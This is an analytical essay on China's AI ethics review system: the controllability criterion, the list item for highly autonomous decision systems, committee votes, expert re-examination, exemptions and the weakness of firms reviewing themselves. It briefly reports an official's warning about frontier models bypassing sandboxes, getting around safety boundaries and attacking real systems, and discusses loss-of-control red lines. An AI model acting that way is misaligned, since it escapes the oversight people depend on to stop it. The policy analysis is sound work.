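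### What Chinese officials said in 2026

In July 2026, Xi Jinping repeated the central phrase of the Norms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, saying that AI should "always remain under human control." He also called for close attention to the risks inherent in the technology and those that follow from its use. His speech endorsed the idea at the highest level of Chinese politics, but he did not propose a way to check whether AI remains under human control.

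The CAC was more specific. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September the senior CAC official Wang Lihong said particular vigilance was needed where frontier models bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside the test. Evaluators can observe each of these behaviours, and Wang's list would make better review questions on loss of control than the present Article 15(3).

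In May the CAC issued guidelines on AI agents jointly with China's economic planner and MIIT. The guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block, intervene in and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. MIIT helped to write this fuller account of control for agents within two months of issuing the AI Measures.

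Other officials used the language of control for different purposes. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, including a platform for monitoring and early warning. Most of his examples in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) were hostile propaganda, cyberattacks and foreign spying, which concern the state's control over people who use AI. He also admitted, less than six months after the AI Measures took effect, that AI was outpacing existing laws and ethical standards.

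Beijing was unsympathetic to American calls for a slowdown, despite its own concern about loss of control. In September, the heads of leading US companies argued for moderating the pace of development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that a China Daily editorial called this a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, thought that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks but framed and ranked them differently. In CNA's account, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can contain.

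### A broad criterion or a measurable one

There is a good case for keeping the criterion broad, because the safe response to a fault differs from one machine to another: a chatbot can stop, a drug pump should carry on at a fixed rate, and a chemical plant may need hours to shut down. A single limit on response time would be pointless for a chatbot and dangerous for a chemical plant. Yang and colleagues add that many AI risks depend on the setting and emerge only in use, so rules written in advance will miss some of them. They also point to the European Union, which could not keep to its timetable for high-risk AI because the technical standards were not ready. Chinese committees did not have to wait for such standards, because they can apply a broad criterion without them.

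The objection to the controllability test is that different committees will reach different answers. Suppose two companies propose the same control software for a chemical plant. One committee accepts a diagram with a stop button, while the other insists on a simulation in which the operator takes over during a leak. Both have followed Article 15(3), although only the second has learned much about control. One committee's standard can also spread to other institutions, because Article 18 allows institutions working together on a project to recognise each other's reviews.

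Committees also cannot simply adopt a reliable test from engineers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI safety were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. Sheehan and Singer judge that the measurement of AI safety is immature everywhere and that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

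The objection is much stronger for loss of control than for ordinary intervention. An engineer and a lawyer on a committee can sensibly judge whether a plant operator has adequate controls, and some disagreement between committees is tolerable. But they cannot tell from a project plan whether a model will evade a sandbox, so they need results from a test that somebody else has designed and must know in advance which results are unacceptable.

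Chinese researchers have proposed such limits. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that AI policy should prepare for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl by setting safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and providing backups that still work when one safeguard fails. Concordia AI's framework for frontier models sets yellow and red lines for loss of control, misuse, accidents and systemic risks. Yang and colleagues think that this approach works for ordinary AI but fails for superintelligence, whose risks they consider impossible to list and measure beforehand. They propose instead an "ethicist AI" that would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and hand the decision to people. A committee would then have to establish that the supervising AI was itself under control, so red lines are more useful to a committee reviewing a project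 now.

The 2026 AI Measures leave most of this work to others. Article 4 calls for a system of AI ethics standards at every level, from trade groups to international bodies. Article 6 encourages work on general tools for risk management, evaluation and auditing, and on assessment methods for particular uses. Article 9 allows institutions to seek certification of how they manage AI ethics. Certification would show that a company has a proper procedure, but not that anyone can stop its products. Article 34 allows local authorities and ministries to write more detailed rules, and scientific societies to write guidelines for their own fields.

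Version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework grades AI risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. A common scale could help ethics committees decide which projects to review most closely, but it grades how much harm a system might do, not whether people can stop it.

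The most promising project is a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which China had begun drafting by September 2026. Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard includes tests of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox and stops when told to, an ethics committee could ask for the results under the existing rules, without any change to Article 15(3).

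## Which systems count as highly autonomous

Ethics reviewers apply the controllability criterion to every AI project they review, but only projects on the re-examination list also go to a panel of outside experts. Highly autonomous decision systems are on both versions of the list, as item 7 of 7 in the annex to the 2023 Measures and item 3 of 3 in the annex to the 2026 AI Measures.

The item covers only projects that meet all four conditions. The project must be research and development, its product must be an automated decision-making system, the system must have a high degree of autonomy, and its intended setting must carry risks to safety or personal health.

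The wording first appeared in the Chinese central government's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). Officials kept it in the final text that September, in the AI draft of August 2025 and in the 2026 AI Measures, but did not define "high" at any point in those three years and two public consultations.

### The four conditions

Neither set of measures defines research and development. The nearest official definition, in Article 2 of the 2021 Norms, covers scientific research, technology development and product development, and separates these from supply and use. Under that definition, a steelmaker that trains a control system for its own furnaces is doing research and development even if it never sells the system, while one that installs somebody else's finished system is not.

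In this list item, "automated decision-making" (自动化决策) probably refers to any system that turns data into a choice without a person making that choice each time. A program that forecasts river levels and leaves the flood gates to an engineer would not count. Article 73 of China's Personal Information Protection Law uses the term for programs that automatically assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. That definition seems too narrow here, because the list item is about danger to people and would then leave out a machine that steers a vehicle or runs a chemical plant.

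The degree of autonomy is the hardest condition to apply. Article 52 of the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, explains that "at least" includes the number itself but does not define autonomy. Article 33 of the 2026 AI Measures, which covers time limits and the names of authorities, does not define it either. MIIT's official explanation of April 2026 repeats the item without clarifying it, then describes the procedure.

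Autonomy could mean that a system runs for a long time without help, like a lift that follows fixed rules for years. It could also mean that a system is free to choose how to reach a goal, like a software agent that chooses every step of an hour-long task. The Chinese phrase, 高度自主能力, means roughly "a high degree of autonomous ability", which fits the agent better than the lift. Because the phrase also describes what a system *can* do, a developer should not be able to take a fully autonomous system off the list just by promising to supervise it.

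Road transport is further ahead in grading autonomy. A draft guide to market access for connected vehicles, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, separates conditional from highly automated driving. On the usual scale, a conditionally automated car drives itself but a person must take over when it signals, while a highly automated car can bring itself to a safe stop. In 2025 the China Road Traffic Safety Association drafted a standard for grading the autonomy of road transport systems, *自主式道路交通系统自主化水平分级*. An ethics committee could use such a scale to assess a vehicle, but it would be little help in assessing other systems, such as a ventilator.

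The condition on the setting is broader in Chinese than in English. The word 安全 means both safety and security, so the item may cover settings where the danger is a cyberattack. MIIT's text also has the character 等 ("and the like") after the two kinds of risk, which CSET's English omits, so similar risks may count too. The item sets no minimum level of risk, and nearly every workplace has some. The main limit comes from the word 面向 ("aimed at"), which means the developer must intend the system for a risky setting, so the mere possibility of such use is not enough.

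### How lawyers and officials read the item

Most commentators have only paraphrased the item, but their paraphrases differ in ways that would change which projects it covers.

| Reader | Version of the category | Effect on its reach |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Repeats the official wording | None |
| CSET, in its introduction | Highly autonomous systems "that could endanger human life" | Narrower, because lesser injuries drop out |
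| Zhong Lun | Automated decision-making systems, "particularly those with high autonomy", where safety or health concerns are "clear" | Wider on autonomy, which becomes an example, and narrower on the setting |
| Geopolitechs, in its commentary | "Highly autonomous" in one passage and "highly automated" in another, with no mention of the setting | Much wider, because a great deal of ordinary software is highly automated |

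The official wording prevails over all of these, but a company that relied on one of the paraphrases could easily misclassify its project.

Zhong Lun's guide also gives three criteria for putting an activity on the list: the risk inherent in the technology, including its maturity and controllability; the likelihood, severity and extent of possible ethical harm; and whether the activity is justified and necessary, given its intended users or setting. The 2023 Measures do not contain these criteria. They would help a committee assess a borderline project, but it could ignore them without breaking any rule.

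Gu and colleagues reproduced the item without interpreting it. They regretted that regulators had not defined a different phrase more precisely, the "ethically sensitive areas" of research that determine whether an institution must have a committee. They thought MOST might later publish guides or answers to common questions.

The list's purpose offers some further guidance. The April 2023 draft called it a list of "high-risk" activities. The final text dropped that label and kept only a longer description, "emerging S&T activities that may generate significant ethical risks and challenges". Jiang (2023) likewise wrote in the China Daily report *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* that the second review targets "relatively high" ethical risks. A committee could reasonably conclude that the item covers only serious cases and exclude minor hazards, such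 as a robot vacuum cleaner that someone might trip over, but it still would not know how serious a risk has to be.

### Where a chatbot fits

A general chatbot is more likely to fall under one of the list's two other AI items. It barely counts as an automated decision-making system, because it usually gives an answer and leaves the user to decide what to do. Its developers also don't intend it for a dangerous setting. The same model is more likely to count as highly autonomous if a company connects it to an emergency call centre and lets it decide which ambulances to send.

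The better match is the item on algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social awareness. A chatbot that explains history and current affairs to millions of people can clearly guide social awareness, but it is less certain that it can mobilise people. Either ability would be enough under CSET's translation, which joins them with "or", but MIIT's Chinese text uses 和 ("and"), which read literally requires both. A developer could argue that its chatbot mobilises nobody because it speaks to one person at a time, though this argument is weak if the model can also write thousands of posts for a campaign.

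The remaining item covers human-machine fusion systems (人机融合系统) that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health. The 2023 list places it directly after clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces, which suggests that it means technology physically joined to the body, such as a powered limb that responds to nerve signals. But Chinese researchers also use "fusion" for people and machines that think together without being physically joined. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review article, discusses this kind of fusion in military, medical and driving applications.

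Under the looser meaning, a companion chatbot that talks to a lonely person every night would probably count as highly autonomous. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent ethical risk of AI. A committee using the narrower meaning could leave the chatbot out of this item, however dependent its users became. Many public chatbots may avoid expert re-examination anyway, because there is an exemption for services that other rules already regulate.

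### Six hard cases

A lorry with nobody in the cab belongs on the list because roads are dangerous and the lorry makes its own decisions from moment to moment. Zhong Lun's report on smart vehicles, *智能汽车风控全景报告*, links the absence of direct intervention by a human driver to problems on which law and ethics offer no agreed answer. When a person is involved, the classification depends on the degree of autonomy. If the finished lorry will always need a driver who takes over on request, a developer can argue that its autonomy is only moderate. A safety driver who is present only for the tests doesn't change the classification, because the team is still developing a lorry that can drive without one. A remote operator who watches twenty lorries doesn't reduce their autonomy much either.

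Autonomy is also the deciding question for a surgical robot that proposes cuts but does not make them, since surgery clearly carries health risks. The review article on human-machine fusion distinguishes decisions led by a human, led by a machine and made jointly. If the surgeon studies each proposal and makes the cut herself, she leads, and the robot is probably not highly autonomous. The answer would be different if she had two seconds to object before the robot made the cut, or if a software setting allowed it to cut without her. Even a robot that only proposes cuts might need expert re-examination under the item on human-machine fusion systems with a strong effect on life and health, so its developer should check that item as well as the one on autonomy.

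A credit-scoring model may reject thousands of applicants without human involvement, and it fits the legal definition of automated decision-making better than any of the other examples. It is not on the list because of the setting in which it is used. Being refused a loan can ruin someone, but the harm is financial, and the words "and the like" would have to be read very broadly to treat that as similar to a risk to safety or health. The model still needs ordinary ethics review if its development uses personal data. Zhong Lun also reported in 2023 that draft rules on data protection audits would have auditors check whether such models had passed ethics review.

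A power-grid controller easily meets the condition on setting, because a blackout can stop lifts, traffic lights and medical equipment at home. But the two meanings of autonomy give different results. A protective relay cuts off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, but it follows a fixed rule, so few engineers would call it highly autonomous. A learning system that redirects power across a province and finds responses its designers never wrote down should be on the list, even if an operator can override it. If committees measured autonomy only by the absence of human intervention, they would send the relay to the experts and might miss the learning system.

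A general coding agent with internet access probably falls outside the literal wording of the item, again because of its intended setting. The agent is highly autonomous on almost any reading, since it can write programs, run them and correct its own mistakes for hours. But its developer intends it for office software, where an error normally wastes time or money.

That result is hard to defend, because an agent that can write and run code on the internet can also attack a hospital's computers, the kind of behaviour Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about. Since 安全 includes security, a committee could treat the open internet itself as a risky setting and put the agent on the list. It would have a good argument, but the measures don't oblige it to read the item that way. The outcome also depends a lot on the fields of use that the developer names in its application. The same model could be described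 as an agent for "software development" or for "maintaining hospital systems", and only the second would clearly need expert re-examination.

A system that a Chinese hospital buys abroad and only installs is not on the list, because the hospital does no research or development. If the hospital retrains the system on its own patients' records, it has started to develop it. The 2026 AI Measures are also limited to activities within China's territory. The 2025 draft had the same limit, and CSET explains in a note to that draft that the Chinese phrase does not cover Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. A system developed in Hong Kong and used in Shenzhen therefore counts as foreign in this respect.

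The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's guidance, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), in force since February 2025, extends ordinary ethics review to the purchase and operation of AI products. For expert re-examination, it uses the national list, which is still limited to research and development. Two hospitals in Chongqing could therefore run equally autonomous systems, one developed in China and one imported, and outside experts would have examined only the Chinese one, even though patients face the same risk from both. Other rules, such as medical device licensing, may separately cover the imported system.

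### Who decides whether a project is on the list

A ministry could avoid some of these disputes by setting a numerical threshold, such as a limit on how long a system may run without human approval. But as with the controllability criterion, no single number would suit every machine, and the limit would soon be out of date. Developers could also get around it by adding an approval step that people click through without reviewing anything. An open description lets a committee consider what a system does in practice.

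The authorities can also change the list without rewriting the measures, because both annexes provide for "dynamic" adjustment. The April 2023 draft tied changes to developments in science and technology. The final text ties them to "work requirements", which gives officials more freedom but makes it harder to predict when they will act. The AI items stayed the same from that draft to the 2026 AI Measures, even though AI agents became far more capable in that time, so the flexible list had brought little practical benefit so far.

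The more serious weakness is that the developer's own ethics committee first decides whether a proposed project is on the list. Article 5(4) of the 2023 Measures gives it this task, and Article 10 of the 2026 AI Measures gives AI committees the same duty. The committee decides after the research team has described the system and its intended use. The outside panel therefore sees only the projects that the developer's side has classified as listed.

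A company has a reason to classify narrowly, because a listed project faces a second examination and more frequent follow-up reviews. Committees have some protection against this pressure, since they must work independently and include members from other institutions, and anyone may report a violation. Starting a listed project without expert re-examination is itself a violation. But a committee that honestly takes "high" to mean "without any human supervision" has not obviously done anything wrong, even if most experts would disagree with it. Neither set of measures provides for routine outside checks of projects that a committee has left off the list.

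Chongqing's forms show that an authority may see little of the committee's decision. The project registration form has one line for whether the project is on the re-examination list and none for the reasons. The annual form has a space for the number of projects that went to expert re-examination. If a maker of driverless vehicles reported zero, an official could question the figure, but the forms would not include the committee's reasoning.

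Leaving the first decision with the committee is still defensible, because it knows the project better than a ministry would, and a ministry would need a very large staff to classify every AI project in China. The problem is that the committee has so much discretion and does not have to explain how it used that discretion. Under Article 34 of the 2026 AI Measures, MIIT could require committees to record why a project is not highly autonomous, and could publish examples. Together these would largely correct the problem without a fixed threshold.

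## How ethics review and expert re-examination work

Every AI project that needs ethics review goes to an ethics committee first. The 2026 AI Measures set out the steps, and the 2023 Measures supply details they omit, such as the majority a committee needs to approve a project.

### Applying for review

A research team starts by assessing the ethical risks of its own project. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, the committee writes the method for this assessment, and the head of the project must apply for review if the project falls within the measures' scope. Zhou, Sun and Zhou warn that risk is hard to quantify and that few methods for doing so exist. They suggest borrowing from the drug regulator's guideline on the benefits and risks of new medicines, though that guideline would not help much in assessing AI systems such as power-grid controllers.

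The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list them all in a single notice. The time limit for a decision starts only when the committee accepts the application, and neither set of measures limits how long acceptance may take.

Some researchers have no ethics committee to apply to. Under the 2023 Measures, they or their institution had to commission another institution's committee, whereas under the 2026 AI Measures they apply to a service centre. An international project must also pass the ethics review required by each partner's country.

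### The committee's vote

A committee has at least seven members, and at least five must attend the meeting. The committee can call in the applicant to explain the plan and can invite outside consultants, who do not vote. Under Article 16 of the 2023 Measures, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, so four votes if five attend or five votes if seven attend.

The medical rules are stricter because they require more than half of *all* members to agree. In a committee of 15, at least eight would have to approve a medical study, while four could approve an AI project if only five members attended. Zhou, Sun and Zhou explain the change as a concession to institutions outside medicine, especially small ones and those with new committees.

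Read literally, Article 16 requires a two-thirds vote to reject as well as to approve. If five members split three to two, they can do neither and must find an option that four of them support, such as asking for changes.

The 2023 Measures gave committees four options: approve, approve with modifications, review again after modifications, or reject. The 2026 AI Measures list only three, omitting approval with modifications. Geopolitechs' English version translates the middle option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text (修改后再审) requires another review. If members want a better emergency stop, they should now review the new design before approving it. However, the Chinese list ends with 等 ("and the like"), so a committee could argue that the old option is still open.

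The committee generally has 30 days to decide. It can extend this limit if a case is complex or needs more documents, but it must state the new limit. The measures set no maximum for the extension. Days are calendar days unless a rule specifies working days.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal, but only to the committee that made it. The 2026 AI Measures added deadlines. The applicant has three working days to appeal, and a committee that finds the grounds sufficient has seven working days to decide again.

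### Simplified and emergency reviews

Under a simplified procedure, two members chosen by the chair can review a project without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than the routine risks of daily life. The 2023 Measures also allowed this for risks equivalent to those of a health check-up, but the AI text omits that comparison. The procedure also covers small changes to an approved plan and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. If the two members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the case goes to a full meeting, so they can approve a project but not reject it.

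The emergency procedure is for public emergencies, such as an earthquake after which a team might want to send out rescue robots it has not finished developing. The committee generally has 72 hours, which under the 2023 Measures includes the expert re-examination if the project is a listed one. The 2026 AI Measures add that the stage before re-examination should generally take no more than 36 hours. If the 72-hour total still includes re-examination, that leaves 36 hours for the experts' work and the committee's final decision.

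A product launch deadline does not count as an emergency, and Article 39 of the 2023 Measures forbids using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. Under the 2023 Measures, a committee with no member from the relevant field must bring in a consultant for an emergency review. The 2026 AI text is less strict and provides only that the committee may do so when necessary.

### Expert re-examination

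The committee's approval of a listed project is only preliminary. The institution must then ask a government department to convene a panel of outside experts to re-examine the project, a step that CSET translates as "reconsideration". The panel can stop the project, but it does not review projects that the committee has rejected.

The 2023 Measures let institutions apply to a local authority or to the national department for their industry, without specifying who should go where. The 2026 AI Measures divide the work:

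- Central enterprises, which are state-owned companies directly under the central government, apply to the relevant national department. So do universities, research institutes and medical institutions directly under central Party or state bodies.
- Everyone else applies to the provincial-level department responsible for AI ethics.
- If several institutions share a project, the lead institution applies for all of them.

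A private firm and a central enterprise could therefore develop the same driverless lorry and have it reviewed by panels that different authorities had chosen. Zhou, Sun and Zhou thought it very likely that panels would apply different standards, because they lacked experience and established criteria. Some projects with hidden risks would then go ahead, while safer ones might not.

The panel receives the original application, the committee's preliminary opinion and anything else that the department asks for. It has at least five members, drawn from specialists in the field and from experts in areas such as ethics and law. The Chinese text of the 2023 Measures counts all of them toward the five, although CSET's English translation could be read as requiring five specialists plus the ethicists and lawyers. A five-member panel might have three engineers, an ethicist and a lawyer. Nobody from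 the committee that reviewed the project may sit on the panel.

Two-thirds of all the panel's experts must support its opinion, so being absent has the same effect as voting against the opinion. On a panel of five, four must agree. The panel can only approve or disapprove, so a three-to-two vote produces no valid opinion. The measures contain no rule for this case.

Zhou, Sun and Zhou suggested that panels also be able to approve a project with conditions or after changes. Article 30 does not provide for this. Experts who like a project but want a stronger way to stop the machine would have to persuade the firm to amend its plan before the vote, or disapprove and wait for a new application.

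The department generally reports the panel's opinion to the applicant within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion. It cannot lawfully let the project start if the panel disapproves, because a listed project must pass both stages. Neither text provides for an appeal against the opinion or requires anyone to publish the panel's reasons.

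### What the panel judges

Article 29 of the 2023 Measures directs the panel to examine the committee's first opinion, and the 2026 AI Measures keep this approach. The experts judge whether the opinion complies with Chinese law, national rules and ethics requirements. They also judge whether it is reasonable, meaning that it fully and appropriately assesses the project's ethical risks and the measures for controlling them.

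The re-examination is closer to an appeal than to a second trial. The panel asks whether the committee had good grounds for thinking that people could control the lorry. That differs slightly from asking whether they can, because a committee might weigh every risk in the application sensibly and still be wrong if the engineers had overlooked a fault in the brakes.

In practice the experts can learn much more about the system than this suggests. They have the whole application and may ask both the researchers and the committee to explain it. Article 29 also lets them examine any other content they think necessary. A braking specialist who sees that the emergency plan cannot work can hardly judge the committee's opinion reasonable if it accepted that plan. Zhou, Sun and Zhou recommend on-site inspections where necessary, although the measures do not mention them.

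But the panel has no duty to test anything, and no separate standard for controllability. Zhou, Sun and Zhou write that comparable bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States review high-risk research directly, and that funding can depend on the result. The Chinese panel starts from the ethics committee's opinion, so it is a good safeguard against a careless committee but a much weaker one against a fault that does not appear in the documents.

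To be reasonable, the first opinion must also take into account the needs of technological development and "the actual situation of China's S&T [science and technology] development", in CSET's translation. An ordinary safety test has no such requirement. If the safest design for a driverless lorry needs a backup steering computer that no Chinese supplier can yet make, a committee might accept a simpler backup with a lower speed limit, and the panel could find that reasonable given China's stage of development.

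The same words could also support a stricter result. If several Chinese firms already install the better computer, an opinion that accepted anything less would not reflect the actual state of Chinese technology. The text makes the interests of industry part of a judgement about risk, though it does not give development priority over safety. It also makes the standard change over time, so a safeguard that passed in 2026 could be inadequate a few years later.

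Zhou, Sun and Zhou write that re-examination should not become an obstacle to innovation. They warn against a familiar pattern in Chinese regulation, in which strict control stifles an activity and loose control leads to chaos. They recommend caution and different treatment for different kinds of risk. This advice is sensible for a panel facing an unfamiliar technology, but it gives the experts little help in deciding how much risk to accept.

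### Service centres

The 2026 AI Measures introduced service centres, mainly for institutions that cannot run their own competent committee. Earlier texts had only called for officials to explore the idea. Provincial authorities and national departments may set up a centre at an existing institution, with full-time staff, and must supervise it. Other institutions can commission it to review AI projects, train their people or give advice. A department can also entrust it with expert re-examinations.

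Small firms have the most to gain. Zhou, Sun and Zhou wrote in 2024 that small and medium-sized companies would struggle to run a proper committee alone, and that most companies in AI and other new fields had almost no ethics review arrangements. A firm with 12 employees can hardly find seven suitable members, including an ethicist and a lawyer.

Article 11 of the final text forbids a centre to both review and re-examine the same project, since it would then be checking its own work. The draft of August 2025, in CSET's translation, let centres do both kinds of work and did not include this ban. The Chinese sentence uses the word 同时, which usually means "at the same time", but re-examination always comes after the first review, so a ban on simultaneous work alone would have no effect. The ban must therefore mean that one centre cannot do both, even months apart.

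The ban still leaves some room for conflicts of interest. A centre could advise a firm on its application and then review it, because the ban does not cover advice. Two centres under the same provincial department could also split the work, with one reviewing the project and the other re-examining it.

The rules on meetings are looser for centres too. Under Article 14, centres "may" refer to the committee's rules when organising a review, so it is doubtful whether a centre must have five people present. If a centre handles a re-examination, the panel must still meet the requirements of the 2023 Measures.

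### When expert re-examination is unnecessary

A listed project can skip the panel if other officials already regulate it and check its ethics. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures grants this exemption where the state uses "administrative approval" or similar measures that include compliance with ethical requirements. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures adds registration and filing, which can be lighter procedures than approval. It names deep synthesis (software that generates or alters images, sound or video), algorithmic recommendation and generative AI services. According to MIIT's official explanation, the purpose is to ease the burden on companies.

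Translators disagree about the ethical condition. In CSET's translation of the draft, which has almost the same wording, ethics must be both a condition for approval and part of regulatory oversight. Geopolitechs uses "or" instead of "and". The Chinese text has only a comma between the two. "Or" makes more sense for filing, which may not involve approval.

The exemption will mostly affect the list's item on systems that can mobilise public opinion, because that item covers recommendation algorithms and public chatbots. It could also apply to some highly autonomous systems. For example, a generative AI agent that is offered to the public and operates hospital equipment could be on the list for its autonomy and still qualify for the exemption as a generative AI service. A firm could also claim the exemption for a driverless lorry if vehicle licensing included a real check on ethics. Driverless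 lorries are in none of the three named fields, but the Chinese list of fields is open-ended and Article 34 covers approvals of any kind.

Even then, the project skips only the expert panel's re-examination. The firm's committee must still carry out the first review. The project remains on the list, so the rules on more frequent follow-up reviews should still apply.

An exempt project may get its outside check much later. Expert re-examination takes place before the research starts, when the design is easier to change, whereas a company typically files a service once it has something to offer the public. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. If officials accept that proof without examining the review itself, only the company's own committee will have examined the ethics of the system. The exemption is reasonable where the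 other authority does its own review, but Article 26 does not require that authority to use independent experts.

### After approval

The committee generally checks an approved project at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or terminate the research at these follow-up reviews.

Geopolitechs compares this to the "dynamic regulation" of medicines. The timetables are similar, but the company's own committee does the checking, and the outside experts return only if the risks change greatly. The committee can also use the simplified procedure for a project that has had no major adjustments. Neither text excludes listed projects from this, so two members could carry out the six-monthly review of a listed project such as a driverless lorry.

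Between reviews, the head of the project must report changes in risk. The 2023 Measures mention changes to the plan and to outside conditions. The 2026 AI Measures also require the head to identify changes promptly, which should include an ability the system acquires during training without any change to the plan. If the change in risk is major, a listed project needs a new ethics review and another expert re-examination. The measures do not define "major", so the decision to involve the experts again depends first on the project's head and then on the committee.

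Institutions also have to keep the authorities informed through a national platform that MOST runs:

- They register a new ethics committee within 30 days of setting it up.
- They register a listed project within 30 days of its approval, with the plan and the results of both reviews.
- By 31 March each year, they report on the committee's work and on the progress of listed projects in the previous year.

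Service centres also register and report, and since 2026 MOST has had to share the AI records with the other departments. Registration comes after approval, so it is a notification rather than another permission. Ordinary projects do not need individual registration. Chongqing's guidance also requires committees to keep a log of every project they review, with the procedure, the reviewers and the date.

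### A driverless lorry from application to follow-up

Suppose a private firm in Chongqing wants to develop a lorry that carries goods between two warehouses with nobody in the cab. Its ethics committee has nine members, two from outside the firm. One member designed the lorry's brakes, so she declares a conflict of interest in writing and takes no part in the review. Seven of the other eight attend the meetings.

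| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The head of the project applies but forgets the emergency plan. | The committee asks for all missing papers in one notice. |
| 12 March | The committee accepts the completed application. | It should decide within 30 days, by 11 April. |
| 2 April | Four members vote to approve and three vote against. All seven then agree to ask for changes. | Approval needs five votes out of seven. |
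| 30 April | The committee reviews the new plan and supports it by six votes to one. | The approval is preliminary, because the project is on the list. |
| 7 May | The firm applies to the provincial-level department, which receives the papers the same day. | The department should reply within 30 days, by 6 June. |
| 28 May | A panel of five approves by four votes to one, and the department tells the firm a week later. | Approval needs four votes out of five. |
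| 10 June | The committee gives its final approval by seven votes to none. | The decision follows the panel's opinion. |
| 2 July | The firm registers the project. | The deadline is 10 July. |
| 3 December | The committee holds its first follow-up review. | It should do so by 10 December. |

On 2 April, the members disagree about what the lorry should do in tunnels, where it loses the radio signal that lets a remote operator stop it. In the first plan, the lorry drives on until it reconnects. Three members object that nobody could stop it for several minutes. In the new plan, the lorry slows down as soon as it loses the signal and pulls into the nearest emergency bay. The members can also consult an ethical guideline for driving automation research. MOST released it in July 2025, with different norms for different types of system, according to *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*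 (Wang, 2025).

The panel then asks whether the committee was right to be satisfied with the emergency bay. One expert doubts that the bays are close enough together and votes against the project. A second vote against would have blocked approval, even with a majority in favour. If the developer had been a central enterprise, it would have applied to a national department, and different experts would have judged the same plan.

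The whole process takes 101 days, including four weeks for the changes. That is not a long delay for a project that will probably last years.

In September the firm decides to take the safety driver out of the test lorry three months earlier than planned. The project head must report this to the committee. If the committee considers it a major change in risk, the firm needs a new review and a new panel before going ahead. The firm withdraws the idea.

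At the follow-up review in December, the committee finds that the emergency stop works but the firm has not trained the remote operators on the night shift. It suspends the night tests until they are trained. By 31 March 2028, the firm reports on the lorry's progress and the committee's work during 2027.

### Firms reviewing themselves

This system is open to an obvious criticism because a company chooses the people who judge its projects. No official or outside panel has to approve an ordinary AI project before the work starts, although Geopolitechs calls the procedure a "quasi-administrative approval process". Committee members who want to keep their jobs may find it hard to stop a product their employer is counting on.

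There was evidence of weak review before the AI Measures. Zhou, Sun and Zhou describe committees that stamped research proposals without examining them because grant application deadlines left no time, and some of those projects had no proper review afterwards. Institutions often cared more about the speed of a review than its quality, and some deliberately avoided setting up a committee they knew they needed.

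Besides the rules on independence and outside members, the measures include other safeguards against this. The institution must provide its committee with staff, offices and money. Members must withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and interfering with a review is a violation. Chongqing's guidance adds that members must declare conflicts for every project, with a written record, and that those with a conflict must leave both the discussion and the vote.

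These rules work best against personal conflicts, such as a member who owns shares in a supplier or designed part of the system. They do much less about the interest all employees share in their company's success. If working for the firm counted as a conflict, most of the committee would have to recuse themselves. Neither set of measures specifies how a firm should choose members or protects them from removal after an unwelcome vote.

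Outside members alone cannot make up for this. The measures do not set their number, so a committee of seven might have only one. If five members attend, four employees can approve a project against the outsider's vote. The 2026 AI Measures may even allow a committee to meet without an outsider. They require members from the categories in their Article 10 to be present, and that article names backgrounds in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. The 2023 Measures refer to a list that expressly includes people from other institutions.

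Expert re-examination is a better answer, because a government department chooses the panel and the firm's committee members cannot sit on it. Zhou, Sun and Zhou see the list as part of a shift in who makes final decisions, from the institution to experts and the public. They are right about the experts for listed projects, since a firm cannot lawfully proceed without the panel's approval. The public has no role in the procedure beyond the right to report violations.

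The experts can also have conflicts of interest. People who understand driverless lorries well enough to judge one have often worked, or hope to work, for the companies that make them. Panel members must say whether they have a "direct interest" in the project, but the measures do not specify whether that includes past consulting work or a post at a competitor. Sichuan's science department built its pool of experts from people recommended by government departments and research institutions, and gave preference to those with experience or training in ethics review. Zhou, Sun and Zhou thought it risky to rely on the experts' honesty when a project promised high returns, and called for stricter rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality than the 2023 Measures contain.

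## Stopping and overriding machines in the sector guidelines

An ethics committee can stop a research project, but this does not ensure that anyone can stop the machine the project is building. Under Article 19 of the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, a committee may suspend or terminate research it has approved. Article 17 of the 2026 AI Measures provides for the same power over AI projects. A committee has no controls of its own, so it uses this power by telling people to stop work. In an emergency it would act too late, because someone would first have to tell it about the problem.

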